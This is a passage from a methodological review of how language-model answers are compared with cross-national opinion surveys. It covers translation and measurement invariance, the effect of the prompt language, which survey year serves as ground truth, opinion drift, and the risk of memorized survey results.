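Welzel and three co-authors, including Ronald Inglehart, replied in *Non-Invariance? An Overstated Problem With Misconceived Causes* (2021). They argue that the arithmetic of closed scales alone can make a test fail, so a failed test does not show that people understood the questions differently. When nearly everyone in a country chooses the same end of a scale, the answers have little variation to correlate with anything else.

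This effect can be strong. For example, two countries might answer the same two yes-or-no questions. In the first country, half the people say yes to each question, so the answers can correlate perfectly. In the second, half say yes to one question and 95% say yes to the other. The correlation there cannot exceed 0.23, even if everyone who says yes to the first question also says yes to the second. A test that requires equal correlations in both countries will fail even though nobody misread either question.

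Welzel and his co-authors also question the assumption that answers to the questions in an index must correlate. They compare a value index to a price index, which can combine rent and the price of bread whether or not the two move together. They propose judging an index by whether it relates to other things, such as a country's institutions, as theory predicts, and they report that non-invariance had little effect on those relationships.

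Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2022) replied to Welzel and his co-authors in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*. They point out that factor analysis for ordered categories already deals with answers bunched at the end of a scale. They also object that Welzel and his co-authors give too little reason for treating values like a price index, and that doing so makes an index harder to validate. Their most important objection is that the proposed alternative test, comparing an index with outside variables across countries, already assumes that the index's scores are comparable. For example, if translations in richer countries were easier to agree with, the index would correlate with wealth even if attitudes were the same everywhere.

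Welzel and his co-authors are right that a failed test does not identify the cause. But the scores still haven't been shown to be comparable, and a good correlation with national wealth or democracy cannot show that they are. Meuleman and colleagues therefore have the better argument, which is to keep running the tests, preferably with methods designed for ordered answers.

### Single questions compared with scales

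Most scores of how closely a model resembles a country compare answers one question at a time, and researchers cannot test a single question for measurement invariance. They can still report that a model's answers match those Germans gave to the German wording. But claiming that the model shares Germans' attitudes requires evidence that the translated questions are equivalent.

A scale made up of several questions lets researchers test whether the translated questions ask the same thing, and averages out some translation errors. If translation shifts the intercepts of ten questions by independent random amounts with a standard deviation of 0.5 points on a ten-point scale, the shift in their average has a standard deviation of only about 0.16 points.

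Distances calculated question by question don't have this advantage, because a shift in either direction adds to the distance. A model that otherwise matched the country perfectly would be 0.40 points away on the average question, however many questions there were, and its alignment score would be 0.044 lower. That loss is about as large as the difference between DeepSeek-R1's scores for the United States and Germany. As with sampling noise, the loss is smaller when the model's answers really differ from the country's.

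Averaging the items on a scale does not remove a habit of agreeing unless the scale balances statements that point in opposite directions. Invariance among people does not guarantee that a model's answers fit the same equation, so a model's score on a human scale needs a separate check.

### Asking the model in the respondents' language

The two best-known experiments on questioning a model in the respondents' language reached opposite conclusions. Using that language seems an obvious way to give the model the question that the respondents answered.

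Durmus and colleagues had their Anthropic model translate the GlobalOpinionQA questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish because human translations were not available for all of them. Co-authors who were native speakers rated 100 translations on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average ratings were 4.84 for Russian, 4.88 for Turkish and 4.62 for Chinese. Translating the questions did not move the model's answers towards those of the languages' speakers. Even in Russian, its answers remained closer to those of Americans than to those of Russians.

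Translations with high average ratings can still contain errors in individual questions. One question asked whether people should be able to call publicly for violent protests or whether the government should be able to prevent such calls. The Turkish version kept "should" in the first option, but the second literally says that the government can prevent them, which is closer to a statement of fact than a judgment about what ought to happen. The model chose the first option in Turkish, while 57% of Turkish respondents had chosen the second.

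Another mismatch appeared in both the English and Turkish versions, so translation did not cause it. Respondents rated the importance of a wealthy family on a scale from 0 to 10, but the model received a list that ran "not important at all", 1, "very important", 2, 3 and so on up to 9.

Liu and colleagues used the official WVS questionnaires, so the models were given the same wording as the survey respondents. They used GPT-4 to translate only the instructions, and checked the translations. They chose ten countries that the WVS had surveyed in a single language and tested eight models in three conditions: with no mention of a country, with an instruction to answer as someone from the country, and with that instruction plus five real answer distributions from the country. Switching from English to the country's language raised the alignment score in over 82% of the 240 combinations of country,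 model and condition.

The condition that doesn't mention a country is the closest to what Durmus and colleagues did. These are its alignment scores, averaged over the eight models.

| Country | English | Country's language | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | 0.809 | 0.837 | 0.028 |
| China | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.024 |
| Japan | 0.842 | 0.864 | 0.023 |
| Germany | 0.841 | 0.861 | 0.020 |
| Russia | 0.859 | 0.877 | 0.018 |
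| Brazil | 0.854 | 0.870 | 0.016 |
| South Korea | 0.846 | 0.854 | 0.008 |
| Argentina | 0.860 | 0.867 | 0.008 |
| Chile | 0.881 | 0.887 | 0.006 |
| Uruguay | 0.863 | 0.864 | 0.001 |

In this condition the score rose in 64 of 80 cases (80%). A gain of 0.0003, such as Llama 3's in Japanese, counts the same here as a gain of 0.05. Still, the average score rose for every country, which would be unlikely if language had no effect. The three Spanish-speaking countries gained least, and Uruguay's score rose for only three of the eight models. Liu and colleagues suggest that questions in Spanish elicit an average of the views across Spanish-speaking countries rather than the views of one country.

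### Why the two results differ

Both results can be true because Liu and colleagues checked whether a country's score rose, whereas Durmus and colleagues looked at which countries the model was closest to. DeepSeek-R1's score with China rose from 0.817 in English to 0.850 in Chinese, but its score with the United States was 0.897 in English. Unless switching to Chinese lowered the American score by almost 0.05, the model was still closer to Americans than to Chinese respondents.

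One country's score might also rise because the model's answers in Chinese are closer to those of people in every country, not just that one. This could happen if, for instance, the model spread its percentages more evenly. Scoring the same Chinese answers against all 66 countries would show whether it did, without any new queries.

The prompts differed just as much. Durmus and colleagues had the model complete a sentence about which option "my answer would be". Liu and colleagues told their models to state percentages based on "how humans may respond". A model given this instruction in Chinese may reasonably estimate how Chinese people would respond. The scores fit this explanation. For China, switching to Chinese raised the average score to 0.837, and an English instruction to answer as a Chinese person raised it to 0.836. For Germany, both methods gave 0.861. Language may therefore have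 worked as a hint about whom to imitate, without changing the models' default answers.

If the official translation makes a statement easier to agree with, it may shift the model's answers in the same direction as the respondents' answers. Part of the gain could then come from the model reacting to the same wording, rather than from knowledge of the country's opinions. Researchers could separate the two effects by asking the model both the official version and a new translation in the same language, then comparing each set of answers with the human answers.

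The age of the model does not fully explain the difference. When the prompt did not mention a country, GPT-4 and both DeepSeek models gained in all ten countries, but GPT-5 gained in only six, the same number as GPT-3.5. Competence in the language seems to matter up to a point. When Liu and colleagues tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5, Chinese prompts lowered the score with China for the two smallest models and raised it for the four larger ones. German prompts helped only two of the six sizes, including the largest.

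The choice of measure is also unlikely to be the main cause of the disagreement. Liu and colleagues compared their alignment scores with Jensen–Shannon divergences, which are closely related to the measure that Durmus and colleagues used, and found correlations of 0.86 to 0.93, depending on the model. But they did not run this check on the language gains. The different tests and prompts are enough to explain most of the disagreement, although only an experiment that varied one feature at a time could confirm this.

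### Official and machine-translated questionnaires

*Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri, 2026) varied the translation while keeping the language fixed. Five models, including GPT-5.2, answered the official English, Spanish and French versions of the Political Compass four times each. This online test has 62 statements and gives an economic score from left to right and a social score from libertarian to authoritarian. The models then answered Spanish and French versions that the researchers had translated from the English with DeepL, a machine translation service. The DeepL wording differed from the official Spanish wording in 55 of the 62 statements.

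Machine translation reproduced the broad pattern of results. A model's average answers to the same statement in the official and machine translations correlated at 0.946 in Spanish and 0.944 in French. Of the 13 differences between languages that did not depend on just a few statements, 12 remained when the translation changed.

Some individual results still changed. On the economic axis, Qwen 2.5 was 0.31 points further left in Spanish than in French with the official translations, but 1.06 points further right with the machine translations. Mistral Large's leftward shift from English to Spanish shrank from 1.72 to 1.19 points and began to depend on which statements the test included.

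A high correlation is also limited evidence of equivalence, because answers can rise and fall together from statement to statement while differing in level. If a new translation raised every answer by the same amount, shifting the intercept in the earlier equation, the correlation would still be 1. The researchers tested the effect of rewording by translating the English statements into German and back, which changed 53 of the 62. The answers to the two English versions correlated at 0.920, yet the economic scores of four of the five models moved to the right by between 0.9 and 2.5 points. The two versions ran in separate sessions, so wording may not account for all of that movement.

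Changing the language moved the models in different directions. From English to French, GPT-3.5 moved 4.8 points to the right on the economic axis, while GPT-5.2 moved 1.7 points to the left. If French prompts simply brought out the opinions of French speakers, models that start from almost the same position should move in the same direction. But the test includes no survey of French people, so it cannot show whether either model moved closer to their opinions.

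Earlier research on political questionnaires is just as mixed. In their review, Levy Yeyati and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Helwe and colleagues that used machine translations into 33 languages and found that the prompt's language moved models about two and a half times as far as an assigned nationality did. They also cite Weeber and colleagues (2026), who found very few significant differences across German, English, French, Spanish and Italian on 239 statements from voting advice websites. Weeber and colleagues kept only the six of 15 models that gave stable answers to reworded prompts. Some of the language effects in other studies may therefore reflect models that change their answers whenever the wording changes.

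### Smaller European languages and Asia

Rystrøm and colleagues used Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese prompts to test whether models follow the values of a language's speakers or those of Americans. They told each model to imagine surveying random people on a topic and to write out the responses. GPT-3.5 labelled each response as for or against, and the researchers correlated the shares in favour with those in the WVS and the European Values Study across topics.

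When prompted in Dutch, five of six models from Google and OpenAI were closer in values to Americans than to the Dutch. In Danish, three were closer to Americans than to Danes, and in Portuguese, none was closer to Americans than to people in Portugal and Brazil. Models that scored higher on language tests did not reliably match local values better. Among the OpenAI models, those with higher scores on Dutch tests matched Dutch values less well.

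Because the models never received the survey questions, translation errors in the questionnaires could affect only the human results. Ranking the topics also removes the effect of any habit that raises support for all of them equally. But the method introduces noise, with the models' positions varying more between repeated prompts than human results did between resamples of the survey. Even the best correlations with human values were only about 0.4. Most pairs of the countries studied correlate with each other at between 0.7 and 0.95, so telling Danish values from American ones depends on fairly small differences.

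The original wording of survey questions in Asian languages can be hard to recover. Shankar and colleagues took their questions from Pew surveys that interviewers had conducted in local languages, but the published files give the questions only in English. The researchers therefore paid people a total of $125 to translate them again. About 70% of the translators were native speakers of the language they translated into. Several translators worked on overlapping sets of questions, and a senior reviewer settled disagreements they could not resolve through discussion. The researchers also checked part of the material with machine back-translation. This is more careful than having the tested model translate its own questions, but the models still answered new translations rather than the ones Pew's respondents had answered. The improvements from local-language prompts described earlier could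 therefore underestimate or overestimate the effect of using the original wording.

In countries with several languages, researchers also have to choose which people's answers to compare with the model's. Shankar and colleagues prompted models about Singapore in English, Malay, Chinese and Tamil, but a national distribution mixes the speakers of all four. A model that answered in Malay exactly as Malay speakers do could still score badly against it. Liu and colleagues avoided the problem by leaving such countries out of their language test. The WVS records the language of each interview, so researchers could instead compare a model's answers in Malay only with those of people interviewed in Malay.

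## Which year's survey counts as the truth

Public opinion changes, so a survey describes a country only at the time of the interviews. A claim that a model resembles Bangladeshis refers to those who answered in a particular year. Answers from another year might give a different result, even if the question and its translation stayed the same.

### When the interviews took place

| Data | Interviews |
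|---|---|
| WVS Wave 4 | 1999–2004 |
| WVS Wave 5 | 2005–2009 |
| WVS Wave 6 | 2010–2014 |
| WVS Wave 7 | 2017–2022 |
| Joint file of the European Values Study and WVS Wave 7 | 2017–2022 |
| OpinionQA | April 2017 to July 2021 |

Countries in the same survey wave can be surveyed years apart. In *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) list the most common interview year for each country and wave they studied. For Wave 7 it is 2017 in Argentina, 2018 in Chile and Germany, 2020 in Canada and Iran, and 2023 in India, after the wave's official end. A ranking based on Wave 7 can therefore compare a model with Argentines and Indians who answered six years apart.

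Even papers about change over time can give the dates of a survey wave instead of the years a country was surveyed. *ChronoCulture* opens with a shift in Canadian attitudes to abortion between 1999 and 2022. Those are the first year of Wave 4 and the last year of Wave 7, but Daryani and colleagues date Canada's interviews to 2000 and 2020.

Most of the polls in OpinionQA cover a single subject, so the survey date varies with the topic. If a model matches Americans better on one topic than on another, it may have been compared with Americans from different years. GlobalOpinionQA mixes years even more. Pew has run its Global Attitudes surveys since 2002, and no single round comes close to the 2,203 questions the dataset takes from them, so it must combine many rounds. A country's score is therefore an average over several periods.

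Wave 8 of the WVS has not yet been released, according to *ChronoCulture*, which cites work from September 2026. Nearly all the answers in the latest available wave therefore predate the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

### How far answers move between surveys

*ChronoCulture* pairs the oldest and newest available answers to the same question in the same country. It uses WVS Waves 3 to 7 and the International Social Survey Programme, which repeats each topic about once a decade. This gives 10,360 pairs from 408 questions and 72 countries. All the questions have ordered answers and at least 500 respondents in each country and year.

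One of the largest shifts concerns whether army rule is a good way to govern Bangladesh.

| Answer | 1996 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Very good | 1.0% | 13.1% |
| Fairly good | 5.8% | 25.9% |
| Fairly bad | 23.1% | 22.2% |
| Very bad | 70.1% | 38.9% |

The cumulative shares at the three gaps between options are 0.010, 0.068 and 0.299 in 1996, and 0.131, 0.390 and 0.612 in 2018. The differences between the two years add up to a Wasserstein distance of 0.756 steps, or 0.252 of the scale's length.

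Suppose one model answers this question in the same proportions as model M from the worked example, with 70% of its answers "fairly good", and a second model always answers "very bad". Their alignment scores with Bangladesh are as follows.

| Model | 1996 survey | 2018 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Model M | 0.509 | 0.740 |
| Always "very bad" | 0.874 | 0.622 |

The second model is closer than M to Bangladeshis surveyed in 1996, but M is closer to those surveyed in 2018. Switching surveys changes M's score by 0.231, about twice DeepSeek-R1's gap between the United States and Egypt. That gap is an average over 144 questions, while the 0.231 change comes from a single question with an unusually large shift.

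By the triangle inequality, switching from one year's survey to another can change a model's distance from a country by at most the distance between the two surveys. The shifts in *ChronoCulture* therefore limit how much the choice of year can matter on a single question.

| Distance between oldest and newest answers (scale of 0 to 1) | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.03 | 25% |
| 0.03 to 0.10 | 53% |
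| 0.10 to 0.20 | 18% |
| 0.20 or more | 4% |

Some of the smaller shifts are sampling noise. If a population's opinions stayed fixed at group Z's distribution, two surveys of 1,000 people would still be about 0.017 apart on average, and two surveys of 500 people about 0.024.

Over a whole questionnaire, shifts in a country's answers towards the model's on some questions offset shifts away on others. They offset each other less if the country keeps moving in one direction. Nearly all the countries that Daryani and colleagues studied moved towards the secular and self-expression ends of the cultural map between about 1999 and 2023. A model near those ends would score as more similar to most of them with each new survey wave, even if its own answers never changed.

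Majority-answer agreement misses much of this movement. "Very bad" was the most common answer in Bangladesh in both years, so a model that always gives it would match both times. In *ChronoCulture*, 68.2% of the pairs that shifted by more than 0.03 kept the same top answer, while 8.5% of the stable pairs changed theirs. In the United States, for example, the most common view of conflict between the unemployed and people with jobs changed from "not very strong" in 1987 to "strong" in 1992, although the two distributions were only 0.024 apart.

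### Which wave a model is nearest to

Two studies asked models questions without a date and then checked which survey wave the answers matched best. Liu and colleagues used the 75 questions that Waves 5, 6 and 7 share, and scored each model's stated percentages against each wave. On average, the models were closest to Wave 7, and their scores varied less between countries for that wave than for the earlier ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that the people whose feedback shaped the models hold recent views, and that mobile internet and social media have made recent opinions more common in the training text.

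The choice of countries makes this result less certain. For each model, Liu and colleagues kept only the countries whose Wave 7 score was within 0.02 of the score of the average human (the average of all countries' answers). Most countries scored below that benchmark, so the filter mainly removed poor matches with Wave 7. It removed no country for matching Wave 5 or Wave 6 poorly, so the comparison favours Wave 7. The remaining countries also varied by model, with six for GPT-5 and seven for DeepSeek-R1, and only Hong Kong and Japan on both lists. The researchers dropped three of the eight models because each had fewer than five countries left.

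Daryani and colleagues chose their countries without regard to the models, including all 40 that had data from Wave 7 and at least two of Waves 4 to 6. They asked four recent models for percentages on the ten items of the cultural map and averaged ten repetitions of each answer. Their map weights the standardised items on each dimension equally, so its distances are not comparable with those on the map that Tao and colleagues used. Countries are on average 0.40 units from its centre.

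When the prompt named a country but no year, all four models placed it fairly close to its latest surveyed position. The researchers then found the survey wave nearest to the models' placement for each of the 36 countries whose position had moved noticeably.

| Model | Distance from latest survey | Latest wave is nearest | Average lag behind latest survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.153 | about 57% of countries | 4.5 years |
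| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.177 | 36% | 7.0 years |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.193 | 42% | 6.0 years |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.238 | about 57% | 4.7 years |

On average across countries, every model was closest to the latest survey wave, as Liu and colleagues also found. But for individual countries, an earlier wave was often closer, so Daryani and colleagues conclude that the models' representations of countries are several years out of date.

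The lag probably overstates how out of date the models are. It can't be negative, so any error in placing a country can only lengthen it. If a model's placement were equally likely to be nearest to any of a country's waves, the lag would average one wave for countries with three waves and 1.5 for countries with four, or about 1.2 overall. Claude's lag was 0.97 waves (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 1.25), so by this measure alone its result is consistent with chance. The lags of Gemini (0.67) and Qwen (0.69) were clearly shorter than the 1.2 waves expected by chance.

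Which wave a model is nearest to also depends on the direction of its error. Suppose a country's average answer on whether homosexuality is justifiable, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always), rises from 3 to 4 to 5 over three waves. A model that answers 8 is nearest to the latest wave, but only because it is more permissive than the country was in any wave. A model that answers 2 is nearest to the oldest wave, even if it was trained on last year's text.

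Qwen's short lag may come from overshooting rather than from up-to-date information. It was the least accurate of the four models, yet it had one of the shortest lags. It also placed countries too far towards both the secular and the self-expression ends, the directions in which most of them had been moving.

### Do models know how opinion changed?

Daryani and colleagues found little sign that naming a year in the prompt brings a model's answers closer to that year's survey. Adding the year of the latest survey changed the average distance from that survey by less than 0.01 for every model. This is a weak test of whether a model has learned how a country's opinions differ between years, because a model given no date may already answer for the present.

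Asking about earlier years is a harder test. When the prompts named the year of each wave, the models usually moved countries in roughly the right direction between the first and last survey. The direction was off by less than 90 degrees for 83% to 92% of countries. But for the ten countries that had moved steadily one way, the median movement in the models' answers was only 45% (Claude) to 68% (Qwen) of the real distance. The four countries that had barely changed moved further in the models' answers than in the surveys.

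Since almost every country drifted the same way, a model could get the direction right by applying one general trend to all of them. To check, Daryani and colleagues compared each model's change between two waves with the country's real change over the same years, then shuffled the model's changes among the periods. Shuffling keeps the general trend but breaks any link with the timing of a particular country's changes. It worsened the match clearly for Gemini and barely for Claude, and made no significant difference for GPT-5.5 or Qwen. Only Gemini's result held up when the researchers left out the nine countries with missing items.

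Reversals give another check, because a general trend cannot produce them. Six countries had turned back sharply at some point: Indonesia, India, Jordan, Japan, South Korea and Zimbabwe. With four models, that makes 24 chances to reproduce a reversal. The models turned sharply at the right wave in seven cases, and also covered at least half the real distance in only four of those.

*ChronoCulture* tests single questions instead of positions on a map. The researchers asked six models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, for the percentage giving each answer. They asked each question twice, changing only the year in the prompt. They dropped the quarter of question–country combinations on which a model's undated answer was furthest from every survey, to separate ignorance of a country from ignorance of its history. This left 7,767 pairs per model.

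A prediction counted as accurate if it was within 0.10 of the survey on the scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5.4, the best model on this test, was accurate for both years in 80.3% of the stable pairs but in only 19.5% of the pairs that had shifted by 0.20 or more. Across the six models, both predictions were closer to one year's survey than to the other's in 80% to 87% of the shifted pairs. Each prediction was closer to its own year's survey in only 9% to 15% of them.

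Comparing dated answers with a simple baseline, which uses each model's undated answer as the prediction for both years, shows when a date in the prompt is useful. On stable and moderately shifted pairs, the undated answers were accurate for both years more often than the dated answers, so naming a year did more harm than good. On pairs that had shifted by 0.10 to 0.20, the dated answers were accurate for both years 23% to 37% of the time, compared with 16% to 25% for the undated answers. On the largest shifts, the undated answers never succeeded, because one distribution cannot be within 0.10 of two surveys that are more than 0.20 apart.

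The undated answers were nearest to the newest survey in 46% to 48% of cases, so they were often closer to an earlier one. Chance would give 50% for a question with two survey years and 20% for one with five, so the answers show some preference for recent opinion if most questions had three or more survey years.

### A fast-moving item in Korea

Opinions usually change slowly, so the effect of a single year is hard to see. Kim and Cho (2026), in *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel*, studied the use of digital services, which changes much faster. They had Gemini 3.5 Flash and EXAONE, a Korean model, each answer as about 8,000 invented Koreans. They then compared the answers to eight yes-or-no questions with results from the Korea Media Panel Survey, which is based on interviews with a nationally representative panel of households every June to August.

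The share of Koreans who had used generative AI rose from 13.7% in 2024 to 31.6% in 2025. Gemini's estimate was 26.2 percentage points too high compared with the 2024 survey, but the same estimate was 7.3 points too high compared with the 2025 survey. EXAONE's error fell from 23.4 to 4.9 points.

Using the 2025 survey instead of the 2024 one did not improve the overall match. Gemini's average error over the eight questions was 17.0 points against the 2024 survey and 17.5 against the 2025 survey. Short-video use had also risen between the surveys, from 69.6% to 86.5% of people who stream video online. The models had already underestimated it against the 2024 survey, and Gemini's error on this item grew from 40.0 to 58.0 points against the 2025 survey.

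Kim and Cho also had the models answer the 2025 questionnaire. The average error on it was 19.4 points for Gemini and 15.2 for EXAONE, compared with 17.0 and 13.8 for the 2024 questionnaire and survey. The short-video item accounts for the increase. Without it, matching the year would have reduced the average error from 13.7 to 12.3 points for Gemini and from 14.0 to 9.5 for EXAONE.

The main problem with that item seems to be its wording, which describes short videos with a term that Koreans associate with subscription services such as Netflix. When Kim and Cho named YouTube Shorts, Instagram Reels and TikTok instead, the share of Gemini's simulated Korean respondents who watched short videos rose from 31.6% to 76.8%. A researcher who looked only at the overall error would have concluded that the survey year made no difference, because the wording problem hid its effect.

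The improvement on generative AI does not prove that the models had learned the 2025 figure. Kim and Cho give three possible explanations that their design cannot separate. The models may have learned about recent habits in training, the descriptions of the invented people (which another model wrote in 2026) may have included information about those habits, or the models may answer as if any new technology is widespread. Any model that overestimates the use of a growing technology will look more accurate against a later survey.

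### When the survey changes as well as the public

Comparing survey waves requires questions that appear in all of them, and adding waves leaves fewer such questions. Liu and colleagues used 144 questions for Wave 7 but could keep only 75 of them for Waves 5 to 7, and adding Wave 4 would have left 48. A score on the 75 questions is therefore not comparable with a score on all 144, and a study that goes further back covers fewer topics.

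Some questions are also missing only in particular countries. Daryani and colleagues found that these gaps were concentrated in politically and morally sensitive questions in authoritarian, religious and post-conflict societies. Only eight of the map's 13 components were available for Iraq, and ten each for China and Egypt. The researchers used the same components for a country in every wave and for the models' answers, so that a missing question could not be mistaken for a change of opinion. Excluding every country with a gap would have removed many of the societies where change matters most.

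The set of countries also changes between waves, and only 14 of the 40 countries had data from all four. If a study averages over whichever countries took part in each wave, a model's score can rise because a country it matches poorly dropped out. Comparing the same countries in every wave avoids this.

A change of survey method can also look like a change of opinion. Most WVS interviews are face to face, but some countries have switched to online or postal questionnaires, and people may be franker about sensitive subjects without an interviewer. Suppose that, when asked whether homosexuality is justifiable, 10% of respondents would answer 1 to an interviewer but 5 on a web form. Switching to the web form would raise the national average by 0.4 points and could change a model's alignment score on the question by 0.044, even though nobody's opinion had changed. A study of change over time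 should therefore list the survey method for each country and wave.

### Published results in the training data

The WVS publishes its data and results free of charge, so a model's training text may include the tables that researchers later use to test it. A close match could then come from memorization. A model's default answers might repeat published percentages instead of showing its own tendencies, and a model that imitates Germans well on WVS questions might do much worse on questions that no survey has published. Memorization could also explain why models fit Wave 7 best, if recent results appear more often in the training text.

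The experiments with dated prompts suggest that models are not simply reproducing memorized survey tables, because in most of the shifted pairs, naming a country and a year did not bring out that year's figures. Models could still have memorized the general pattern of the results, or the figures without their year. Daryani and colleagues also caution that a model may contain historical information that a simple date in the prompt does not bring out.

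A model can also match a survey without recalling its results. Gemini 3.5 Flash's estimate of generative AI use was much closer to the results of the 2025 Korean survey than to those of the 2024 survey. According to its developer, the model's knowledge ends in January 2025, months before the interviews for the 2025 survey, so it could not have learned those results in training.

The most direct test uses surveys that postdate a model's training data. Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026) built such a test in *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*, with several years of surveys of cybersecurity staff. They turned off web browsing, and they included GPT-3.5-turbo because its training data end in 2021, earlier than the other models'.

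However, a model may match a later survey less well either because its training data lacked the later results or because public opinion changed. If it matches the earlier survey much better than the later one even on questions where public opinion barely changed, recall of the earlier results is the more likely explanation. WVS Wave 8 will allow this test for every model whose training ended before the survey's release.

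### Choosing a wave

One argument for using the latest wave is that people usually want to know whether a model resembles today's public. This rule is also the simplest to apply and makes studies easier to compare. Its weakness is that "latest" means different years in different countries. If answers to a question move by 0.10 of the scale in 20 years, then at that rate they move by 0.03 in the six years between Argentina's interviews and India's. That is over ten times the margin by which DeepSeek-R1 is closer to the United States than to Chile, so the age of the data could easily determine the order of countries with similar scores.

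Another option is the wave nearest to the end of a model's training data, because the data cannot reflect later changes. This suits a test of how well the model learned from its data. But developers do not always disclose the date (EXAONE's is unknown), and it marks only the end of text that people wrote over many decades. For now, the choice hardly matters with the WVS, because Wave 7 is both the latest wave and the nearest one for any model whose training data ends in 2021 or later. The two rules will select different waves for some models when Wave 8 comes out.

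Pooling several waves gives larger samples, which helps with small groups, and includes countries that missed the latest wave, but the combined distribution may not describe any actual public. Pooling the two Bangladeshi surveys in equal parts would put 54.5% of people on "very bad", although the share was 70.1% in 1996 and 38.9% in 2018. The model that always answers "very bad" would then score 0.748 and M 0.635, so a researcher using only the pooled data would miss that M is closer to the more recent public. Pooling is reasonable for questions whose answers have barely changed, which a researcher can check before combining the waves.

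The remaining option is to score the model against each survey wave separately and report the range of scores. If the prompts don't specify a year, the same answers can be compared with every wave. If the model is closer to the United States than to Egypt in every wave, the choice of year does not explain that result. If the order changes between waves, a claim about which country the model is closer to should give the survey year. Every wave should be scored on the same questions and countries, or the range will mix changes in opinion with changes in the survey.

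For most claims about resemblance, it is best to use the latest survey wave for the main result, list each country's interview year beside its score, and report the range of scores across earlier waves as a check. But if a prompt names a year, such as one asking the model to answer as a Canadian in 2000, the model's answers should be compared with those people gave in that year, even if a newer survey exists.
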